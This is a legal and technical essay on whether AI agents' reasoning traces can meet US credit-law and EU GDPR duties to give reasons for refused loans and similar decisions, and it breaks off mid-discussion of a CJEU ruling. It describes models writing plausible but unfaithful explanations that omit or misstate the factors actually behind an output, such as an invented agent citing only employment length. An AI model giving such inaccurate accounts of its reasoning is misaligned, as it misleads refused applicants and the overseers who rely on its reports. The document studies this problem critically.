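# Can AI agents' reasoning traces satisfy legal duties to give reasons for adverse decisions?

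## What is a reasoning trace, and why does the law demand reasons?

An adverse decision refuses, ends, reduces or worsens something a person has applied for or holds, such as a loan, an insurance policy or a claim. Lenders, insurers and public bodies often have a legal duty to tell the person why. For decades, an employee wrote that explanation or picked it from a list of standard phrases tied to a credit score. Some firms now give part of the work to AI agents, which run on language models and write out reasoning as they go. The result can look very much like a statement of reasons. Whether a firm may use it as one depends on what the law requires and on how accurately the text describes what produced the decision.

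### How a language model writes, and what an agent adds

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It writes a whole letter this way, one token at a time.

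A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Some models write one because the user asked for step-by-step work, others because their developers trained them to. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the square of the third side is 25 + 144 = 169, that the side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 30 cm. Writing the trace can help the model reach its answer, because it can use the 13 it wrote down when it adds the three sides.

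A reasoning trace is still an incomplete record. Between tokens, the model performs a large calculation that is not recorded in words, and at each step it draws on its whole input, including parts that are missing from the trace. For example, a debt figure in a loan file can raise the probability of the word "refuse" without appearing in the trace.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with other software. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as opening a file or querying a credit bureau. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. To handle a loan application, an agent might open the form, fetch the credit report, read three months of bank statements, use a calculator, look up the lender's policy and then write a recommendation.

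The decision can be made at several points in such a pipeline. Sometimes the agent calls a fixed rule or a scoring model, which returns "decline", and the agent passes the result on. The reason then lies in the rule, where anyone with access can read it. In other pipelines, the language model evaluates the file itself and outputs "refuse", so the reason lies in the model's own calculation. In still others, a loan officer decides after reading the agent's memo, and the outcome depends on both the officer's judgement and what the agent included or left out. Many real systems will mix these arrangements, and a firm that wants to state its reasons has to know which one produced the refusal.

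### How far lenders and insurers use language models

Regulators' reports from 2026 describe language models mostly as assistants to human decision-makers. The *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, reported that banks use generative and agentic AI mainly to raise productivity and improve customer service, generally with a human in the loop. It added that banks "may consider expanding their use" to material financial decisions. The OCC also named lack of explainability among the difficulties specific to these systems, and noted that the model risk guidance US bank regulators revised in April 2026 does not cover generative and agentic AI.

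European insurers are at a similar point. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Back-office tools, such as assistants for underwriters and programs that extract data from medical reports, made up 64% of the reported uses. Only 84 of the 957 reported uses were agents, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), but insurers expected wider adoption in claims and underwriting within three to five years.

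Those figures may already be out of date, since the OCC's report generally reflects data to the end of 2025 and EIOPA published its survey in February. Trade journalists describe agents working closer to the decision. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) described a bank's agent that gathers missing documents and verifies the data in mortgage applications. By October, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported that banks were letting AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. In health insurance, PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) described the use of AI in deciding which treatments to approve in advance.

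In such reports, "AI" includes older statistical models as well as language models. The same is true of the finding in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) that 54% of respondents used AI for credit risk modelling. The evidence shows that language models are used to work on the files and memos people rely on to make decisions, but not that refusals by unsupervised language models are common in lending or insurance. A memo that leaves out a factor can mislead the officer who signs the refusal as easily as the applicant who receives it.

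### One refusal and four possible accounts of it

Later sections return to this invented case. An applicant asks for a loan of $15,000. She earns $4,000 a month and owes $1,840 a month on existing debts. She has been in her job for eight months, and within the last 90 days her bank has returned some of her payments unpaid. The lender's agent reads the file and refuses the loan. In its reasoning trace, the agent mentions only her short employment.

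| Lender's rule | Applicant's file | In the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly debts of no more than 43% of income | 46% | No |
| At least 12 months in the current job | 8 months | Yes |
| No returned payments in the last 90 days | Returned payments on record | No |

If she asks why, the lender has four different texts it might offer her.

The raw reasoning trace is everything the model wrote before its answer. It was written when the decision was made, and the model used it to reach the answer, so it has a better claim to show the reasons for the decision than anything written later. But it may be long and full of false starts.

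The lender may not have the raw trace. According to the Cambridge Judge Business School report, 63% of industry respondents build their internal workflows on models from outside suppliers, and some suppliers show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. The summary is shorter and often written by another model. It will also lack any factor missing from the trace, and it may drop others.

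The lender could also later ask the model why it refused. The answer would be an after-the-fact rationale, which the model writes as new text, usually from the file and the known outcome, just as it would write a defence of someone else's decision. Here it might well cite all three broken rules, since all three are in the file. That would be a more complete list of grounds for refusing her, but not evidence that all three had influenced the agent's decision.

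The action log is a different sort of record because the software writes it, not the model. It lists the files the agent read, the tools it called, the rules it ran and the values that came back. European insurers already keep something close to this. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) reports that they log prompts and outputs as part of an audit trail. If the lender's agent had called a calculator, the log would show that the calculator returned the figure of 46% before the refusal, but not how the model interpreted it. The log contains the reason itself only where a fixed rule produced the refusal.

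### Faithful and plausible explanations

Comparing these texts requires a distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, which *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) traces to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is plausible if it satisfies the people who read it, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

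For example, Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. The model reached the answer partly through a shortcut, a stored pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That explanation is correct as arithmetic but leaves out the shortcut.

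Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. They break this down into four conditions. Each stated step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, which rules out a justification composed for a conclusion already reached. The explanation must disclose every critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound, though they relax this condition because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning truthfully. They do not require a transcript of every internal calculation, which matters legally because a notice to a refused applicant has room for little more than the main factors.

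The trace in the invented refusal would read the same whether or not it met these conditions. If the short employment was the only thing that influenced the agent, the trace is faithful, even though the agent overlooked two of the lender's rules. If the debts or the returned payments also influenced it, the trace is incomplete. If the agent refused because of the debts alone, the employment is a pretext, however reasonable it sounds.

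Some researchers use "faithful" in another sense, for text that agrees with the material the user supplied, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns against confusing the two. The agent's trace is faithful in this second sense, because the applicant has been in her job for eight months. A compliance officer who checks the trace against the file will find no error, but the check will not show whether the eight months caused the refusal. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so researchers have to test indirectly whether a trace is faithful to that process, and their methods can give different results.

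Many people who build these systems assume that the trace shows how the model reasoned. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and it classified 217 as relying on that assumption to support their central claims. These included 3 of the 13 papers on law and finance, but 13 papers are too few to say much about those fields.

### What the reasons are for

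The Senate Banking Committee's *Equal credit opportunity act amendments of 1976* (1976), the report on the bill requiring lenders to give specific reasons, was the first to explain why US credit law should require them. The committee saw the new duty as a way to enforce the original 1974 Act's ban on discrimination in lending, because lenders would hold back from discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". It also wanted rejected applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", such as a recent change of job or overstretched finances. If a lender had acted on wrong or inadequate information, the statement of reasons would give the applicant a chance to correct the mistake.

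Another purpose, prominent in European data protection law, is to let the person challenge the decision, which is hard to do without knowing the grounds for it.

A plausible but unfaithful account can defeat all of these aims. Suppose the debts and the returned payments influenced the agent's decision, but the lender tells the applicant only about her length of employment. If the returned payments were her bank's error, she has no reason to get the record corrected. She may wait four months to complete her year in the job, then reapply with debts still at 46% of her income. Or she may prove that she has been there for 13 months and find that the refusal stands. If the agent had responded to something in the file that revealed her ethnic origin, an explanation about length of employment would conceal it.

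General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) gave Terry Fischl an inadequate reason for refusing him a car loan. In 1980 Fischl, who earned about $4,000 a month, asked to finance $12,000 of the price of a $15,000 BMW. GMAC obtained a credit report that wrongly listed one of his two current jobs as past employment and recorded a Sears account in good standing as only an inquiry. GMAC's credit supervisor concluded that Fischl's credit history was too short and too thin, with no record of sustained monthly payments as large as the car would require. In its letter, GMAC told Fischl only that "credit references are insufficient" and marked the section on outside sources of information as inapplicable.

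Fischl sued and lost at trial, but the Fifth Circuit reversed that judgment in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), calling the stated reason misleading, or at best excessively vague. The court found that the letter left Fischl unable to improve his application, correct errors in his record or guard against discrimination. The trace in the invented case is not vague, since "eight months in the job, minimum twelve" is specific. But GMAC's letter had a second fault that a trace can share. The letter omitted several factors that had contributed to the refusal. GMAC's staff gave Fischl fuller reasons when he telephoned, but the court held that this later explanation did not make up for the defective notice.

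## What must a US lender tell someone it refuses?

Two federal laws set out what a US lender must tell an applicant it refuses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, entitles the applicant to the reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates credit bureaus and the firms that use their data, entitles her to know whether information from an outside source counted against her. Congress passed both in the 1970s, and neither has an exception for decisions made by software.

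### The duty to notify

The duty to give reasons comes from section 1691(d) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it took adverse action, it also owes her a statement of specific reasons. Adverse action includes refusing or revoking credit, worsening the terms of existing credit, and declining to lend on substantially the terms she asked for.

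Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues to implement the Act, sets the rules on notices. A notice to a consumer must be in writing, state the action taken, name the lender and the federal agency that oversees it, and include a standard paragraph on the ban on discrimination. The lender can either give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them, in which case it must answer within 30 days of her request (Federal Reserve, 2011).

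The second option is risky for a lender that uses an agent. The reasons may be due three months after the notice, and by then the lender may have replaced the model or lost the trace. The applicant is entitled to the reasons for the action the lender took, and giving the file to the current model and asking why the application failed would produce only an after-the-fact rationale.

An agent can also affect when the first 30 days begin. Under CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, an application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. An agent that fetches the credit report and bank statements could therefore start that period before any employee has looked at the file. If some information is missing but the agent has enough to decide and refuses the application, the lender must give the actual reasons for the refusal and cannot cite incompleteness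 instead.

When someone applies through a broker or an online marketplace, one notice may cover several lenders. If that notice gives reasons, it must show which lender each reason came from. A lender is not liable for the intermediary's mistakes if it supplied accurate information on time and has reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes. That protection covers applications submitted through a third party, so on its terms it does not help a lender that takes the application itself and sends out whatever reasons a vendor's model produces.

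### Specific, principal and accurate reasons

Regulation B requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reasons for the adverse action. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's two examples of inadequate statements: that the refusal was due to the lender's internal standards or policies, and that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score. "Our AI system declined your application" would also fail, because it does not identify what counted against the applicant.

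Under the commentary, the reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. This is the central requirement for using a reasoning trace as a notice, because it ties the stated reasons to what happened in the particular decision. If a lender had excellent grounds to refuse someone for her debts but refused her for something else, the debts do not belong in the notice.

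The regulation doesn't specify how many reasons a lender must give, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. So if a dozen details in a file influenced a model's decision, the lender has to work out which mattered most. The commentary describes ways to rank the factors in a credit score, but not the factors in a language model's decision.

Each reason can be very short. The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In this respect the law requires less than Barez and colleagues' definition of a faithful explanation, which also requires a correct account of how the factors combined. However, a reasoning trace can fail to comply, even if it is three pages long, because it leaves out a principal factor.

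The true reason may also look odd. For credit scoring systems, the commentary requires the lender to disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. It also forbids the lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If a language model marked an applicant down for the way she worded a letter about a late payment, the same approach would require the lender to tell her so, rather than give a more conventional but false reason.

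Many lenders pick their reasons from the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms, which CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces. The list includes "length of employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". Under the appendix, a lender whose real reason is not on the list must add it or tick "other" and explain, and may not tick the closest reason instead. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

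The second of those phrases is nearly the one the Fifth Circuit rejected in *Fischl*, where GMAC's real concern was the length and depth of the applicant's credit history. The case shows that a court will compare the notice with what the lender's staff actually thought, not just check whether the phrase is familiar. GMAC's credit supervisor could be asked what the concern had been, but a lender whose agent made the decision has no comparable witness, because the model's answer would be another after-the-fact rationale.

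### Scores, judgement and fixed rules

The commentary has separate rules for different methods of deciding.

| How the lender decided | Where the stated reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring system | The factors actually scored |
| Judgmental system | The factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision" |
| Scoring and judgement, with the applicant failing at one stage | The stage she failed |
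| A score in a grey band, followed by a refusal on judgement | Both stages |
| A rule that calls for automatic denial | The specific factor that triggered the rule |

A general-purpose language model, prompted with a lending policy and a loan file, would normally count as a judgmental system under Regulation B. The regulation, as the CFPB reissued it in the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), recognizes a credit scoring system as sound only if lenders derive it from data on applicants and validate it statistically. It classifies every other way of evaluating creditworthiness as judgmental.

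But the rule for judgmental systems refers to "the person making the decision", and the agent is not a person. If a loan officer decides after reading the agent's memo, the rule can apply to the officer, and the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed. If the officer approves the agent's refusal without opening the applicant's file, it is hard to say that the officer reviewed any factor in it. If no human is involved, the lender has to apply the rule by analogy, treating what the agent read as what the "person" reviewed.

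The action log would help with that last reading because it lists the files the agent opened. It would not be enough by itself, because an agent may open a bank statement that has no effect on its decision, and the regulation requires the principal reasons, not a list of everything in the file. The general accuracy test applies whichever category the agent belongs to.

The rules for mixed systems matter more as agents call other tools. Suppose an agent requests a credit score, the applicant passes, and the agent then refuses her after reading her bank statements. The reasons the lender gives her must come from the agent's review, even if the score used some of the same factors. If the lender sends her the scoring model's standard reason codes because its software already produces them, it would be giving reasons from a stage she passed. The lender must therefore know which stage she failed,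 which it can find in the log.

### When the lender used a credit report

The FCRA (15 U.S.C. § 1681m) adds separate duties when a lender refuses a consumer wholly or partly because of information in a consumer report. According to the Federal Reserve (1997), the lender's notice must name the reporting agency, give its contact details, and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The notice must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report if she asks within 60 days, and that she can dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries was one of them.

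Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the ECOA notice is meant to reveal the lender's reasoning and guard against discrimination, while the FCRA notice is meant to alert the applicant to negative information that may be wrong. A lender can combine the two notices in one letter, but the contents of one can't replace those of the other. Under the commentary, a lender does not give a specific reason by telling the applicant that a credit report contributed to the refusal, or by listing the factors that lowered her credit score. If it refused her because of overdue debts in the report, it must tell her that the overdue debts were the reason.

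The FCRA also has a lower threshold than Regulation B, which is concerned with principal reasons. The FCRA duty applies even if the credit report was only part of the basis for the refusal. A language model draws on its whole input at every step, so if the input includes the report, the lender will struggle to show that the report contributed nothing. It is safer to send the FCRA notice whenever the agent had the report in its input and refused.

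The disclosures a lender owes after finding an unfavourable rental history also depend on how it got the record (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). If a consumer reporting agency supplied it, the lender must give the full FCRA notice. If it came from another outside party, such as a landlord, the lender must tell the applicant that she can ask what the information was. If she supplied it herself, the FCRA requires neither. An agent that chooses its own sources may get the record differently for each applicant. Its trace might include "rental history" without the source, but a properly kept log will identify the tool that returned it.

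### The notice in the invented case

In the invented case, the agent's trace mentioned only the applicant's eight months in her job. Suppose the lender's notice therefore gives "length of employment" as the sole reason. The phrase is specific enough and appears on the sample form, but whether the notice is lawful depends on what caused the refusal.

If her employment was the only principal reason for the refusal, the notice complies, even though she also broke two of the lender's other rules. The lender is reporting why it refused her, not every ground it could have used. Adding the debts and the returned payments would make the notice less accurate.

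If the debts were also a major factor in the agent's decision, the notice breaches Regulation B, even though everything in it is true. If the agent refused her because of the debts alone, the lender has given her a false reason and withheld the real one. Checking the notice against the file would not reveal either breach.

The answer is easier if a fixed rule made the decision. Suppose the agent passed her figures to a rule engine, which found that her debt-to-income ratio of 46% was above the 43% limit and returned "decline". This is an automatic denial, so the lender must disclose the debt-to-income ratio as the reason. The log records that reason, but the trace gives a wrong one.

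The lender may also owe her an FCRA notice. If it took her monthly debts from a credit report and that figure played even a small part in the refusal, she is entitled to the bureau's name and a free copy of the report. The trace mentions only her employment, which she had stated on her application, so a lender that relied on it to decide which notices to send might conclude that it had used no outside information.

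A lender in this position might defend the false notice as an inadvertent error, which Regulation B excuses. The error must be mechanical, electronic or clerical, and must have happened even though the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. The lender has to prove this, and must correct the error as soon as it finds it. The excuse suits a printer fault or a software bug, but a lender that copied its agent's traces into its notices without ever testing their accuracy would have a much weaker case, since it would have no relevant procedure to point to.

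### The two CFPB circulars

Discussions of AI and adverse action notices often rely on two circulars that the CFPB published before its leadership changed in 2025. The CFPB addressed its circulars to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law, to help them interpret it consistently.

In Circular 2022-03, on complex algorithms, the CFPB took the position that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons even if its model is too complicated for the lender to identify them, and that not understanding its own technology is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that explanations computed after a decision only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation.

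In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist in the sample forms if the listed reasons did not reflect the real ones. It also wanted more detail where lenders drew on unusual data. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what she bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too general as the reason.

Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said that it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back its own enforcement, and that it saw no reliance on the old guidance strong enough to justify keeping it. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it might reissue some documents, but that it would not enforce or rely on the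 withdrawn documents during its review.

Some commercial guides still treat Circular 2023-03 as if it were in force. *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a compliance page published eleven months after the withdrawal, says the circular "still requires" specific and accurate reasons. The circular no longer applies, but lenders must still give such reasons because most of that duty never depended on it.

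| Requirement | Source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give specific reasons | ECOA | In force |
| Give the principal reasons, and more than "internal policy" or "failed our score" | Regulation B, section 1002.9 | In force |
| Do not tick the closest reason on the sample form if it was not the factor used | Regulation B, Appendix C | In force |
| Describe accurately the factors actually considered or scored | Official commentary | In force |
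| A complex algorithm is no excuse | Circular 2022-03 | Circular withdrawn; the Act and regulation still contain no such excuse |
| Give extra detail when using unusual data | Circular 2023-03 | Circular withdrawn; depends on how a court reads "specific" |

The withdrawal matters most for the last row. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is no vaguer than "length of residence", which the commentary accepts. An applicant could reply that "purchasing history" doesn't tell her what to change or dispute, which was the fault the Fifth Circuit found in GMAC's letter.

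The argument that an algorithm is too complex to explain is weaker. The regulation does not excuse a lender from accurately describing the factors its model considered, even if the lender cannot identify them. The official commentary has firmer legal standing than the circulars had, because the Act protects lenders that follow an official interpretation in good faith. Courts can still reject the CFPB's reading, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the statute.

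Enforcement has weakened more than the law has. In the same notice, the CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and pointed out that state authorities, the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators have overlapping powers. Applicants can also sue under the ECOA, as Fischl did, for actual losses and punitive damages of up to $10,000. But they first need a reason to suspect that the lender's notice is false, and a plausible notice will not give them one.

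### Changes to Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB then amended the regulation itself, issuing a final rule on 22 April 2026 with an effective date of 21 July. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the three main changes. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

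The notice duties did not change. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, lists section 1002.9 among the parts the rule left untouched. The corrected text of the proposal, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), is consistent with this. It amended other sections and kept a comment reminding lenders to send the usual notice to people who do not qualify for a special credit programme. Another CFPB rule, of 1 May, removed "denial-reason data", but only from what lenders must report to the government about small-business loans, and applicants keep their right to be told why they were refused.

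Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed another suit in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that this suit concerns the same three changes. Neither case is about notices, so a lender's duty to give reasons should be the same whoever wins.

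The rule may still make accurate reasons more important. Now that the effects test is gone, a neutral criterion is discriminatory under the revised commentary only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. An applicant who suspects this has to show why the lender actually refused her, and the stated reasons are often the only explanation she has. A lender whose agent gives an acceptable reason for every refusal also avoids much of the pressure against discrimination that the Senate committee expected the duty to create.

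### What bank supervisors have added

Federal bank regulators have issued two documents on models and AI in 2026, and neither sets a standard for the reasons an AI agent gives. On 17 April, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced revised guidance from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance replaced their 2011 guidance on testing and controlling models, and the OCC rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them.

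Those exclusions cover everything the invented lender uses. The 46% comes from simple arithmetic, the three limits are fixed rules, and the agent is generative AI. The guidance would have covered only a statistical scoring model. Even where the guidance applies, supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. The regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

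The OCC went further on 4 November, when it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The title follows a September executive order that told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners are to look more closely at more important uses. A bank can classify its systems by the consequences of failure, how much decision-making it hands over and how much human oversight there is, rather than by how advanced the technology is. By those criteria, an agent that refuses loans by itself should rank well above one that summarises files.

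But the framework creates no new expectations for banks, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework for ignoring the risk to fair lending when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons. Even if that criticism is justified, an examiners' guide cannot reduce a bank's duty to applicants, which comes from the ECOA and Regulation B. Better guidance could, however, make examiners check whether the reasons in a bank's notices are true, which few applicants can do for themselves.

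In November, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that the rent and employment records lenders use in underwriting can act as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reported. A short time in a job, for example, may be more common among women returning to work after having children. The invented applicant's notice cites this kind of record. "Length of employment" could accurately describe what the agent considered, yet she could not tell from it whether the lender was measuring her reliability or penalising her for something the law protects.

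## What does European law entitle a person to be told?

A lender in the European Union must comply with data protection law as well as credit law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs almost any organisation that uses information about identifiable people, so the same articles apply to a refused loan, a stopped benefit and a rejected phone contract. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is called the controller. While US credit law entitles every refused applicant to reasons, however the lender decided, the GDPR's main right to an explanation applies only when software made the decision without meaningful human involvement. Where that right applies, it can require more than a short list of factors.

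### What the GDPR provides

| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | When the controller obtains data from her (13) or from someone else (14) | Notice of any automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Article 15 | When she asks | A copy of her data, and the same information about the logic |
| Article 22 | When a solely automated decision significantly affects her | A ban with three exceptions, and safeguards such as human intervention |
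| Recital 71 | As a guide to interpreting the articles | An explanation of the decision, as one of the safeguards |

Article 13 requires the controller to provide the information when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so the information can only describe the method in general. Article 15 repeats the wording, but a person can make a request under it after a refusal. The controller then normally has a month to answer.

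Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for the person or affects her to a similar degree. The controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on the contract or on her consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

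The software need not be sophisticated for a decision to count as automated. If an agent passes an applicant's figures to a rule engine and the lender sends out the resulting "decline" without review, the decision is as automated as if the language model had judged the file. A loan officer's signature does not necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

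Article 22 also prohibits basing an automated decision even partly on information that reveals someone's health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership, unless she has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. This is hard to comply with when an agent reads bank statements, which may show payments to a clinic, a church or a union. A lender can't show that the model didn't use those payments just because the trace doesn't mention them. The lender would have much stronger evidence if it removed them before the model read the file.

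### The dispute over a right to an explanation

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation, but Article 22 does not. A recital is part of a law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties by itself. Scholars therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right.

Goodman and Flaxman popularised the idea of a "right to explanation" in 2016, when they argued that the new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would in effect create one. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi published a rebuttal, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that legislators had put the right only in a recital, which is not binding. They also argued that Articles 13, 14 and 15 must all concern how a system works in general, because Article 15 uses the same words as the other two, which apply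 before there is any decision to explain.

Selbst and Powles replied the same year that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that she must learn enough from it to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

On the narrow reading, the lender in the invented case could send the applicant the description of its agent that it gives everyone, but on the broad reading it would have to explain why it refused her application.

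### When a score is itself the decision

Before settling that dispute, the courts had to decide who owes the explanation when one firm calculates a score and another refuses the loan. The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law when national courts ask for them.

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely someone is to meet payment commitments. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman whom a lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information from the bureau. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods.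 It would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and it added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so the loan applicant took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it had decided nothing. The lender might have to explain that logic but could not, because it had received only the score.

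The CJEU closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused almost all loan applications from consumers with insufficient scores. The CJEU held that when a lender draws this strongly on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions and owed the person information about the logic behind the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person never invokes it.

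This reasoning could apply to AI agents that supposedly only advise. Suppose an outside company runs an agent that reads loan files and sends lenders recommendations, which they nearly always follow. If that company is a controller, as SCHUFA was, its recommendation may well count as the decision, and it would owe the applicant an explanation. A company that only runs the agent on a lender's instructions is a processor under the GDPR, and the lender remains responsible.

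The judgment is harder to apply when the agent and the loan officer belong to the same lender. The Court was concerned about a three-party arrangement in which one firm knows the logic and another refuses the loan. A single lender does both, so the argument would be about whether its officer was meaningfully involved. Much the same evidence would still matter. If the lender's records showed that officers had overturned 4 of the agent's last 2,000 refusals, it would have trouble arguing that the agent only assisted them.

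### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more.

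The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the agency provided nothing further. When CK asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, the council decided that the agency had already done enough, and she had to sue again.

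More seriously, the administrative court in Vienna then saw clear indications that the agency's account was contrary to the facts. The information the agency had given CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet its profiling for the phone operator had led to the conclusion that she could not afford €10 a month. CK had reason to doubt the account only because the score conflicted with the refusal. If the score had been low, the agency's claim of "equal weighting" could have been just as false without anyone noticing.

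An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the agency disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify this information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

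The CJEU first compared the different language versions of Article 15. Some require useful or relevant information, while others put more emphasis on the information's importance. The English "meaningful" can suggest both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also noted that where the English version has "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles".

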